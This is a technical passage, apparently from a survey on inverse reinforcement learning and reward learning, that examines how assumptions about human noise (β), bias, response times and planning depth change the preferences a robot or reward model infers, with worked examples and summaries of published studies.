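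They also argue that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. In their proof, they compare the two extremes. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from a choice, and at infinite β it rules out every reward that doesn't make the choice optimal. Between these extremes, its confidence can dip as β rises and one candidate reward overtakes another in probability.

The remaining proposition is not true in general. It states that for people who never make mistakes, the true reward maximises the likelihood of their choices whatever β the robot assumes, which would make a low guess harmless for such people. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. In the earlier example with three dishes, Ana is more likely to order tofu if beef is worth 0 to her than if she likes both equally, although tofu is an optimal choice in either case.

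A weaker claim is still true. Under the true reward, the model gives an optimal choice a probability of at least one divided by the number of options, whatever the assumed β, but the probability it gives a mistake can approach zero as β rises. The advice to guess a low β therefore still holds, though a robot that follows it may overestimate how strongly people feel, which matters when it has to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

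### When the mistakes are not random

Real people also make systematic mistakes, so Ghosal and colleagues simulated three kinds of biased chooser. Each followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 but applied it to distorted values. They then compared three robots that learned from demonstrations: one with β set to 1, one with β fitted by calibration, and one given the exact form of the bias.

| Simulated person | How the person values actions | Effect of fitting β instead of assuming 1 |
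|---|---|---|
| Myopic | With a discount factor γ that is too low | Less regret |
| Extremal | By paying too much attention to the most intense reward along the way | Less regret |
| Optimistic or pessimistic | As if good outcomes, or bad ones, were likelier than they are | No improvement |

Even where fitting β helped, the robot given the person's bias often did far better. Fitting β limits the damage by making the robot trust a biased person less, but it gives the robot no information about which way the person tends to err. For optimistic people, the best β also varied from one reward to another, so the value measured on the calibration rewards was a poor estimate of the best value for the next.

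When people were very myopic (γ = 0.1), the robot with the fitted β did worse than the one that knew about the myopia, even though the Boltzmann model described these people well by the usual checks. The best β was almost the same for every reward, and the predicted behaviour was very close to the actual behaviour. But the model fitted the behaviour about equally well with any of the sampled rewards, so the true reward could not be identified from the behaviour.

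A plausible reason is that, at γ = 0.1, a reward three steps away counts for a thousandth of its value. A person who discounts this steeply acts almost at random unless a reward is immediately available, and a low β reproduces near-random behaviour under any reward function. A robot that models short-sightedness as noise can therefore predict what the person does without learning what the person wants.

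### Which evidence to ask for

The value of β also affects which questions are worth asking. For each type of feedback, Ghosal and colleagues computed how much the most useful question would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, and comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even though β was the same for both types of feedback.

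When a person chooses almost at random, a robot can learn more by asking them to compare two paths than by watching a demonstration, because a demonstrator chooses from a large set. Suppose that only 2 of 20 possible paths would help the robot tell apart the rewards it is still considering. The person will demonstrate one of the other 18 about nine times in ten, but the robot can ask for a direct comparison of the 2 that matter. If the person is reliable, a demonstration is more informative because it is evidence against many alternatives at once, while a comparison answers one yes-or-no question.

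Jeon and colleagues found that a robot should start with demonstrations and then move on to comparisons, but they assumed that people never err. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the limit where β goes to infinity and every answer becomes a hard constraint. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards and stop commands the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, whereas optimal demonstrations only identify what is best. For noisy people, Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that starting with comparisons can be better.

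A robot that chooses its own questions uses β both to pick the question and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop commands. They then gave the robot the correct values at one stage, both or neither. In this setting, the correct values made a large difference when the robot was picking questions, because a robot that assumes β = 1 throughout underestimates how reliable the comparisons are. In another setting, where β = 1 was too high for every type of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, the correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

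They also ran a small study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, and the robot inferred each reward with a β fitted to the other four. The researchers made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be difficult. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was greatest when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

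Seven people are too few to show how much β varies in general, and the study was designed to make one kind of feedback worse. The participants were also pursuing assigned rewards, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge it may be hard to make people adopt. Ana might well read a menu more carefully when she is going to eat the food. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β without a known reward by averaging over the possible rewards, but this brings back the original problem unless the prior fixes the scale.

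### One β for each person

If two people have the same tastes and answer the same question, an observer can work out the ratio of their β values. Suppose Ana chooses tofu 73.1% of the time and Ben chooses it 88.1% of the time. Their log-odds are 1 and 2, so Ben's β is twice Ana's. The overall scale is still unknown, but it is the same for both. The calculation fails if Ben likes tofu more than Ana does.

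*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) describes two methods that learn a reliability for each annotator, and simpler ones that treat all annotators as equally reliable.

People can differ greatly in β. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the correct answer, so differences in taste could not affect the results. The equivalent of β, measured per step of difference between the bars, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a difference of one step, the least reliable person would be right about 61% of the time and the most reliable about 94%. A dataset that pools people with such different β values could easily produce the kind of reversal that happened with Ben, Carla and Dev, although judging angles is not the same as judging what one wants.

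### Comparing answers from language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, to predict these choices with the Boltzmann rule. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) states that developers usually use the same β for all annotators and comparisons.

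The exact value of a constant β hardly matters, because the reward model can rescale its scores to compensate, but assuming that β is constant is risky. Horter and colleagues mention earlier methods that vary it with the annotator's expertise or the difficulty of the question. They propose setting it separately for each judgement, according to how likely the judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a politically active woman. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

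In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias. The judgement then gets its own coefficient:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β drops around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a judgement with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Horter and colleagues chose θ and k by testing combinations on held-out data.

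Their main test used a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They turned each question into a choice between a biased and an unbiased answer, and simulated annotators who mostly preferred the biased one. They then trained a language model with each version of β and measured how often it gave the unbiased answer.

| Biased labels for each unbiased label | β = 1 throughout | β set for each judgement |
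|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. At the 3-to-1 ratio, constants of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, and neither did random values. On a second dataset, with only 21 test questions, the method raised accuracy from about 10% to 49%.

These effects are large, but they probably do not come from a better model of the annotators. When β is positive, noise does not reverse a preference, so a reward model trained on three biased labels and one unbiased label should still favour the biased answer. The method avoids this by giving almost no weight to the labels that the judge rates as unreliable. When the reward model starts with equal scores for both answers, the unbiased label outweighs the other three only if its β is more than three times theirs.

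The formula is better thought of as a way of weighting evidence than as a proper choice rule, because β depends on which answer the annotator picked. If the unbiased answer is worth 1 more, and β is 0.98 for choosing it and 0.02 for choosing the other, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.50, which add up to more than 1. The formula's success depends on the judge's accuracy. Results improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was over 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences can be paternalistic. They defend it for biases that psychologists have documented thoroughly, but it would be much harder to defend for questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

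### Close calls and hidden differences

If annotators split almost evenly between two answers, a reward model with a constant β will conclude that the answers are about equally good. Xing points out that the difference may instead be large but hard to notice, as when one answer is fluent and contains a subtle error. In Xing's model, attention is costly and β depends on the comparison:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

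The reward here is what the annotator would assign after careful thought, and the default covers habits such as choosing the first answer or the longer one. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, default and β. For any set of rewards, and any β for each pair, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. Even without defaults, any rewards that rank every pair the way the majority does can fit the data, whatever the sizes of the gaps between them.

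Low attention also makes each label less informative, so a few careful judgements can be more useful than hundreds of hasty ones. Suppose a developer knows that one of two answers is better by 1 unit and wants to find out which, with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound implies that the developer needs at least 4 labels if β = 1 and at least 325 if β = 0.1. This minimum grows roughly in proportion to 1/β².

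With a single reward function and a constant β, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero, but they generally do not if β varies from pair to pair. Xing looked for loops that did not add up to zero in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. Inconsistency around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. If a single score for each model had been enough to explain the votes, chance alone would have produced a share of 2.5% on average, and the share would have reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

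No single set of scores fully explains the votes, but the best set loses only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. The excess was also no longer significant at the 5% level when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Varying attention is only one possible cause. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and people with different tastes can produce loops even if each person is consistent, as in Dong and colleagues' example.

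### What response times add

How long a person takes to choose is a second measurement, and it can help separate noise from strength of preference. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold on one side. The drift is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the better option, and it increases with the difference in value. The threshold is the amount of evidence the person requires. If we measure both relative to the noise, then

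log-odds of choosing the better option = 2 × drift × threshold

average decision time = (threshold ÷ drift) × tanh(drift × threshold)

Suppose Ana and Ben both choose tofu 73.1% of the time, so an observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart, but Ana takes 1 second on average and Ben takes 4. Solving the equations gives Ana a drift of 0.48 and a threshold of 1.04, and Ben a drift of 0.24 and a threshold of 2.08. Evidence for tofu builds up twice as fast for Ana, but she decides on half as much of it, so her mistakes come from haste, while Ben's come from a weaker preference for tofu.

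A slow drift could also mean that Ben takes longer to read, so it is safer to compare a person's quick decisions with their own slow ones. In Xing's data on rotated bars, average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and almost none about the size of the difference. The response time added 0.035 bits about the size, which is very little for one decision but adds up over thousands.

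*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses response times to train reward models. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model so that faster choices correspond to larger differences in reward. It uses only the order of times within each annotator, so differences in speed between annotators and a few extreme times do not matter. The method treats a comparison without a response time as an ordinary comparison.

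In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with between 61% and 83% of the data. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, the advantage disappeared, which confirms that it came from the times themselves. But those response times were simulated, and in their experiment with language models, they used the level of agreement among annotators instead. It is still unknown how much real response times would help with language models.

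Hesitation is harder to interpret in tasks with many steps, because planning takes time as well. Ana may hesitate at the office door because she finds the sandwich and the noodles almost equally attractive, or because she is working out the route to the noodle shop. In the second case, an observer who takes her hesitation for a weak preference will underestimate how much she wants the noodles.

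## Representing how far ahead a person looks

To model how far ahead Ana looks, an observer has to change her Q-values, not β. Her *planning depth*, h, is the number of steps ahead whose rewards she explicitly considers. Her *leaf value*, which may be zero, is her rough estimate of the rewards beyond that depth.

Ana's choice at a fork in a path is enough to compare the possible models. If she goes left, one step takes her to a bakery with a roll worth 4 to her. If she goes right, the first two steps bring her nothing, and the third takes her to a restaurant where lunch is worth w. Her trip ends with either meal, and she doesn't mind walking. If w is 10 and she looks all the way ahead without discounting, she compares 4 with 10 and prefers the right.

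### Counting a fixed number of steps

The most direct way to model short lookahead is to stop computing the Q-values early. *Value iteration*, a standard method for computing them, starts with a value of zero for every state and takes in one more step of reward in each round:

V₀(state) = 0

Qₖ(state, action) = expected value of [reward + γ × Vₖ₋₁(next state)]

Vₖ(state) = highest Qₖ(state, action)

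After enough rounds of value iteration, the values settle at those of a full planner. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model a myopic person by stopping after h rounds. The person then chooses using Qₕ, which counts rewards within h steps about equally and ignores later ones. With h = 1, only the immediate reward matters.

At the fork, if Ana has h = 2, she computes a value of 4 for left and 0 for right, whether w is 10 or 10,000. If she has h = 3, she computes 4 for left and w for right. If she plans again after every step, her horizon moves forward with her, so even with h = 2, the lunch will be within her horizon one step after she turns right by mistake.

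### Giving later rewards less weight

A lower discount factor also makes Ana short-sighted, but it reduces the weight of later rewards gradually:

Q(state, action) = expected sum of γᵗ × (reward t steps after the first)

The roll keeps its full value of 4, and the lunch is worth γ²w. With w = 10, she prefers the left only if γ is below 0.632, the square root of 4/10. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) represents planning horizons this way, with a separate γ for each person and one reward function for everybody.

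Raising the lunch's value, w, can make a discounter choose it over the roll. At w = 100, she prefers the roll only if γ is below 0.2, and at w = 1,000 only if γ is below 0.063. A person with h = 2 and a leaf value of zero prefers the roll however good the lunch is. The two models also give different results for nearer rewards. If the lunch is worth only 5 but is two steps away, Ana prefers it to the roll when h = 2, but with γ = 0.6 she values it at 3 and takes the roll. At the original fork, with w = 10, she would prefer the left under either model.

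Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that no discount factor can reproduce a cutoff, even if the observer rescales the rewards. Discounting gives every future step some positive weight, whereas a cutoff gives none to steps beyond h. A single choice can fit both, so to tell them apart an observer has to see Ana make several choices, with different rewards at different distances.

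*Hyperbolic discounting* reduces value steeply at first and more slowly later. In its usual form, a reward after a delay of D steps is worth

reward ÷ (1 + k × D)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the lunch is worth 10/3 at the fork, so Ana prefers the roll. Two steps before the fork, however, the roll is worth 4/3 and the lunch 10/5, so she intends to turn right and then changes her mind. Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as she approaches. Short lookahead can reverse a plan in the opposite direction. From two steps before the fork, an Ana with h = 3 sees the roll but not the lunch and plans to turn left. At the fork she sees both and turns right.

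Chan and colleagues use a version of hyperbolic discounting that fits into value iteration:

V(state) = highest expected value of [(reward + V(next state)) ÷ (1 + k × V(next state))]

This makes the lunch worth w ÷ (1 + 2kw) at the fork, which never exceeds 1/(2k). If k is 0.125 or more, Ana prefers the roll however good the lunch is, much as she would with a cutoff. The reversal also disappears, because each extra step adds the same amount, k, to the reciprocal of both values. An observer who chooses this version for convenience therefore can't model the reversal that usually distinguishes hyperbolic discounters from ordinary ones.

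### Stopping a search early

People may also run out of time or patience before they have examined every path. A *search budget* is the amount of computation, such as search steps or positions examined, that a person spends before choosing. If every state offers b actions, looking at all paths to depth h means examining

b + b² + … + bʰ

positions, and the person's depth is the largest h for which this total fits the budget. With a budget of 14, Ana can look three steps ahead where she has two options at each step, but only two steps ahead where she has three. Her depth changes from place to place although her budget does not.

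Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, let chance end the search. In one of their models, the person stops at each further step with probability p and assumes that everything beyond is worth zero. Averaging over every possible set of stopping points is impractical in a large tree, so they used an approximation:

Q(state, action) = reward + (1 − p) × highest Q(next state, next action)

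This approximation has the same form as a discount factor of 1 − p, but the underlying models differ. With p = 0.3, Ana's search reaches the lunch on 49% of days, however good it is. She nearly always turns right on those days and left on the others. With γ = 0.7, she considers the lunch every day, values it at 4.9, and would turn right every day if w were high enough.

A person can also decide how much to search. In the model of Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, each look at a location has a cost, and the person tries to maximise

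expected reward of the chosen path − cost per look × number of looks

Suppose Ana thinks there is one chance in five that lunch is worth 10, and that otherwise it is worth nothing. Without checking, she expects 2 from the right and takes the roll, which is worth 4. Checking would raise her expected reward by 0.2 × (10 − 4), or 1.2, so she checks only if the penalty for checking is less than that. If she instead thought there was one chance in fifty of a lunch worth 100, she would still expect 2, but checking would be worth 1.92. The possibility of a larger reward can make her look further, which cannot happen if h is fixed.

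### What lies beyond the horizon

A cutoff does not have to mean that the person treats the rest of the world as worthless. With a leaf value, the Q-value becomes

Qₕ = expected value of [discounted rewards of the first h steps + γʰ × leaf value of the state reached]

The leaf value may come from a rule of thumb, such as counting the pieces left on a chessboard, or from experience. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people "plan until habit", working out the first few rewards and then adding a stored value learned from past outcomes. At a planning depth of zero, a person acts purely from habit.

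Suppose Ana has h = 2 and does not discount. Her past walks to the right have paid 3 on average, so she uses 3 as the value of what she cannot see. This is still less than 4, but with β = 1 she turns right 27% of the time instead of 2%. If she moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards each new outcome, one lunch worth 10 raises it to 4.4, and she turns right 60% of the time. If the restaurant later closes, she will not react until she goes there and finds it closed. The table shows how often she turns right under different models, before she has learned of any change in w.

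| Model of Ana, with β = 1 | Turns right if w = 10 | Turns right if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 2, leaf value 0 | 2% | 2% |
| h = 2, leaf value 3 | 27% | 27% |
| h = 3, leaf value 0 | 99.8% | Almost always |
| Discount factor γ = 0.6 | 40% | Almost always |
| Hyperbolic discounting, usual form, k = 1 | 34% | Almost always |
| Random stopping, p = 0.3 | 50% | 50% |

Ana's planning depth affects her choices only where her leaf value is wrong. Kim and colleagues, whose model learns a separate leaf value for each depth, show that with exact leaf values, the average advantage of an action, for a given way of acting, is the same at every h. An observer who gives Ana accurate leaf values is therefore modeling her as a full planner, whatever h is.

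### Not seeing a reward and caring less about it

A person who fails to see the lunch makes a mistake by her own standards if she would have preferred it had she looked. If a friend tells her about the restaurant, she will turn right. A person who sees the lunch but cares less about it because it comes later may have made no mistake, and telling her about it changes nothing. A robot that fetches lunch for both of them helps the first person but may be replacing the second person's priorities with its own.

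Researchers disagree about how to describe a low γ. Chan and colleagues count it as an irrationality because it departs from the discount rate that the task specifies. Yao and colleagues treat differences in γ as differences between people who share a goal but attend differently to the time it takes. They suggest, for example, that doctors who take intensive-care patients off ventilators more aggressively put more weight on immediate changes in the patient's state. Another example is a health app whose users choose between goals for less than a year and goals for more than two, so those who pick a shorter goal do so knowing about the longer ones.

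The distinction is less clear for hyperbolic discounters, who see both rewards and still act against their own earlier plan. A cutoff can also be sensible. If checking the restaurant is more trouble than Ana expects it to be worth, it makes sense for her to take the roll without checking, but it would still be wrong to infer that she prefers the roll to the lunch.

### How far people look

Planning cannot be observed directly, so psychologists build tasks in which different planning depths lead to different choices. Huys and colleagues had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen, each with two exits. Volunteers won or lost money on every move. After learning the map, they had to plan sequences of two to eight moves. A few moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the volunteer's group. Some of these moves made it possible to gain 140 pence afterwards.

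A model with full lookahead predicted 77% of the choices, while the best model predicted 91%. The best model let the search stop at random, and more often after a large loss, and it added an attraction to boxes that had paid well before. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. Stopping there cost the 140 group nothing, because an equally good route always avoided the loss, but it cost the other groups money. The best model did not need different stopping rates for different groups, which suggests that people stopped by reflex rather than after weighing the cost.

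These choices could easily be mistaken for a strong dislike of losses. Someone who stops at a loss of 100 and misses the gain of 140 behind it values the path at −100. Someone who planned the whole path would have to count the loss as 240 to reach the same value. Huys and colleagues tested whether a dislike of losses explained the choices by letting the model weigh losses and gains separately. People did weigh the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gains, but early stopping was still needed to explain their choices.

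Keramati and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes planning shallower. In their task, a first choice led to one of two intermediate states, and a second choice led from there to one of four end states, only one of which held a reward. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time. The reward moved about every five trials.

A person's next choice after a rare transition reveals how many steps ahead she plans. Suppose her first choice leads to the usual intermediate state, and then an unusual transition takes her to the reward. If she plans both steps, she will change her first choice next time, because the other intermediate state usually offers a better route to that end state. If she plans one step and relies on a learned leaf value for the rest, she will repeat her first choice, because the intermediate state she passed through has just led to a reward.

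Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. The group with more time showed stronger signs of two-step planning in its choices. The hurried group showed stronger signs of one-step planning after rewarded trials, but the groups did not differ significantly after unrewarded ones. The groups are small, but a separate analysis that fitted models to all the choices also found shallower planning under time pressure.

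The two experiments seem to disagree about leaf values. Keramati and colleagues point out that a leaf value of zero would have made people indifferent at the first choice, since no reward was within one step, but people were not indifferent. Huys and colleagues tried using learned values where the search stopped, and the fit did not improve enough to justify them. This is probably because every move in their task had its own reward, so even a search that stopped early could favour one move over another. An observer should therefore be careful about assuming a leaf value of zero in tasks where the reward comes only at the end.

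Experience can change depth too. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a search model to people's moves in a board game simpler than chess, in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They found that players looked further ahead as they became more skilled. Gobet and Waters (2023) explain in *Searching for answers* that this result bears on a long debate about whether experts search more deeply or recognise patterns. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that search becomes shallower with experience, because accurate learned values leave less to gain from planning. Both could be true if board positions rarely repeat and everyday situations often do.

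Callaway and colleagues designed a task that let them observe how people search ahead. They recruited 60 people online and excluded 9 who had not followed or understood the instructions. The remaining 51 solved 30 route-planning problems, each with six possible three-step paths. Every location hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, which a person could reveal by clicking on it and giving up 1 point. A model that optimally weighed the point lost on each click against its benefit predicted people's clicks better than older models of search, but it still left most of the variation unexplained.

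People earned about 70% as many points as the best strategy would have, yet in 98.6% of trials they took the best path given what they had uncovered. Almost all the loss therefore came from how they searched. Of their departures from the best search strategy, 28.3% were stopping too early, 6.3% were stopping too late, and the rest were clicking on the wrong location. The screen kept every revealed number in view, so people who plan in their heads probably make more mistakes when choosing a path. But an observer who saw only the chosen paths and knew all the hidden rewards would have blamed noise for errors that came mostly from missing information.

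### Three kinds of variance

Suppose an observer counts the people passing the fork and finds that half of them turn right. Perhaps half the people always look two steps ahead and the other half always look three. Perhaps everyone looks three steps ahead when relaxed and two when in a hurry. Or perhaps each person's depth changes unpredictably from day to day. All three explanations fit the same count, but the observer needs a depth for each person in the first, a depth for each situation in the second, and a probability for each depth in the third.

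There is good evidence that people differ in how they plan. In Callaway and colleagues' experiment, individuals' clicks agreed with the best strategy between 0% and 81% of the time. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) used the same kind of task to estimate each person's cost of looking further ahead, and could recover this cost reliably for around 70% of people. The cost may not be a stable trait, though, because the estimates did not predict people's answers to questionnaires, including questions about how they plan.

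Time pressure and large losses, for example, change how far ahead people plan. Kim and colleagues report that *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) also found that people adjust their depth to the demands of the task. Kim and colleagues themselves studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. A model whose depth could change from moment to moment predicted 64.7% of actions on the road and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 61.7% and 67.5% for a model with a fixed mixture of depths within each attempt.

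Near vehicles, the model gave more weight to shallow planning in the road task and to deep planning in the highway task, so an observer cannot assume that danger always shortens lookahead. However, the estimated shift in the highway task varied a good deal when the researchers retrained the model on the same data. Kim and colleagues describe the inferred depth as a proxy for foresight, which experiments could test by manipulating foresight directly.

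Evidence about changes from one decision to the next is weaker. Keramati and colleagues found that a mixture of one-step and two-step planning described both of their groups best. But their model averaged the values from the two depths within each decision, so it does not establish that people switched between depths. If Ana switches, the observer has to average probabilities instead of values:

P(action) = sum over h of P(h) × P(action | h)

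With h = 2 and h = 3 equally likely, a leaf value of zero, w = 10 and β = 1, this formula gives a 51% chance of turning right. If she instead averages the values from the two depths before choosing, the right path has a value of 5 and the chance is 73%. If w is 100, the chance is still 51% when she switches between depths, but almost 100% when she averages their values.

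## How the assumed depth changes the inferred preferences

Suppose an observer at the fork knows that Ana values the roll on the left at 4, but not whether she likes the restaurant three steps away on the right. Lunch there is worth either 8 or 0 to her, and the observer initially considers these values equally likely. Ana's β is 1, she does not discount, and her leaf value is zero. She turns left.

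If she looks three steps ahead, she compares 4 with w. When w is 8, the probability that she turns left is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e⁸), or 0.018. When w is 0, it is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 1), or 0.982. The prior odds are even, so seeing her turn left lowers the probability that w is 8 from 0.5 to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.982), which is 0.018.

If she looks only two steps ahead, she compares 4 with 0 whatever lunch is worth. She turns left with probability 0.982 in both cases, so the observer's belief stays at 0.5.

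An observer who considers the two depths equally likely has to average the probabilities of the observed choice at each depth. When w is 8, the average is half of 0.018 plus half of 0.982, or 0.5. When w is 0, both depths give 0.982. The probability that w is 8 is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.982), or 0.337.

| Assumed depth | Turns left if w = 8 | Turns left if w = 0 | Probability of w = 8 after a left turn | After a right turn |
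|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 3 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| h = 2 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.337 | 0.965 |

When Ana's planning depth is unknown, seeing her turn right multiplies the odds that she likes the restaurant by 28, while seeing her turn left only halves them. She is unlikely to turn right unless she foresees the lunch and wants it, but she might turn left either because she doesn't want it or because she didn't plan that far ahead. Taking a delayed reward is therefore much stronger evidence of wanting it than declining it is of not wanting it.

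Even a small doubt about depth can change the inferred preferences. If the observer gives h = 2 a probability of one in ten, the probability that w is 8 after a left turn is 0.104, nearly six times as high as when the observer assumes full depth. After a right turn it is 0.980, almost the same as under full depth.

### Ten left turns

Now suppose Ana turns left on ten days in a row. If her depth is unknown but never changes, the observer multiplies the ten probabilities for each depth and then averages the two products:

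- If w = 8: ½ × 0.018¹⁰ + ½ × 0.982¹⁰ = 0.417
- If w = 0: 0.982¹⁰ = 0.834

The odds against w = 8 are 2 to 1, about the same as after one left turn. Further left turns will not raise them, because if Ana always looks two steps ahead, she will keep turning left whether or not she would enjoy the lunch.

If Ana's depth is drawn again each day, the observer averages the probability of a left turn over the possible depths for each day, then multiplies the daily averages. The probability of ten left turns is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if w is 8, and still 0.834 if w is 0. The odds against w = 8 are now about 854 to 1, because if w were 8, Ana would have looked three steps ahead on roughly half of the days and nearly always turned right on those days.

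Right turns can also change the conclusion. Suppose Ana turns left eight times and right twice. If she draws a new planning depth each day, the odds are 3.5 to 1 that she likes the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she always looks three steps ahead will put the odds at about 26 billion to 1 that she doesn't.

Yao and colleagues give each person one planning horizon, while Kim and colleagues apply their mixture of depths separately to each decision. The right approach depends on why depth varies. If Ana plans less far ahead when she is in a hurry, ten rushed lunch hours should count more like ten choices at one fixed depth.

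### Why noise cannot stand in for short lookahead

An observer might hope to keep the assumption of full depth and treat the left turns as noise. When w is 8, a full planner turns left with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(4β))

If w is 8, the probability of a left turn is one half at β = 0 and smaller for every positive β. Ten left turns are therefore most probable at β = 0, where their probability is 1 in 1,024. If w is 0, a high β gives them a probability close to 1. So if Ana likes the restaurant but looks only two steps ahead, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 against the true value, w = 8, even when β is allowed to vary.

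The result is no better if w can be any number. With h = 2, Ana's log-odds of turning right are −4. A full-depth observer who has watched her for long enough will set β × (w − 4) equal to −4 and infer that lunch is worth 4 − 4/β. This value is 2 at β = 2, 0 at β = 1, and −4 at β = 0.5, as if she would give something up to avoid eating there. For any positive β, the observer infers that lunch is worth less than the roll. Lowering β is usually the cautious choice, but here it makes the inferred dislike stronger.

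*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. Rescaling multiplies the values of the roll and the lunch by the same positive number, so it cannot change which is worth more. A chooser with short lookahead, however, leaves the lunch out of the comparison and still counts the roll at its full value.

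Short lookahead causes a smaller error of the same kind when it happens only occasionally. The table shows the value of lunch that an observer who assumes full depth and β = 1 would infer from a long record of Ana's choices if she looks two steps ahead on some days and three on the others.

| Share of days with h = 2 | Inferred value if w = 8 | Inferred value if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100 |
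| 10% | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

If Ana fails to look far enough ahead on one day in ten, she turns left about one day in ten, no matter how good the lunch is. The full-depth observer infers from this that lunch is only a little better than a roll, and more data will not raise the estimate above 6.2.

Assuming too short a depth can also mislead the observer. Suppose Ana actually looks three steps ahead, w is 8, and the observer assumes h = 2 with a leaf value of zero. If the observer doesn't know the value of the roll, they will conclude from her frequent right turns that the roll is worth −4. This error makes her seem to dislike the near reward, whereas assuming too much depth makes her seem to dislike the far one.

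Fitting more parameters does not always help. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. The researchers generated 100 drives and looked for the combination of rewards, β, rate of random choices and discount factor that made those drives most likely. They present the scenario as one where even this combination does not capture the driver's behaviour. They chose it to show that such cases exist, so it is not evidence of how common they are.

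### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues made the broadest comparison of short lookahead with other departures from perfect choice. They began with the equation that value iteration repeats, called the Bellman update:

V(state) = highest expected value of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

They then represented each bias as a change to one part of it.

| Part changed | New version | Person it describes |
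|---|---|---|
| The highest value | An average over actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities | Chooses noisily |
| The probabilities of the next states | Each raised to a power and rescaled | Thinks events are more controllable, or less, than they are |
| The same probabilities | Weighted towards good outcomes or bad ones | Is optimistic or pessimistic |
| The reward | Its logarithm (after adding 1 to its size), with separate scaling for losses | Is insensitive to large amounts and may be averse to losses |
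| The sum of present and future | The larger of the present reward and a weighted average of present and future | Cares about the most intense moment |
| The discounting | A lower γ, only h rounds of the update, or hyperbolic discounting | Is short-sighted |

Unlike soft Q-values, the average in the first row includes no bonus for having many options.

Chan and colleagues simulated every chooser. With real people, they could not have assigned a bias or checked the inferred reward against the true one. Their results show what would follow if people had exactly these biases. In most of the experiments, the robot also knew the kind and strength of the bias.

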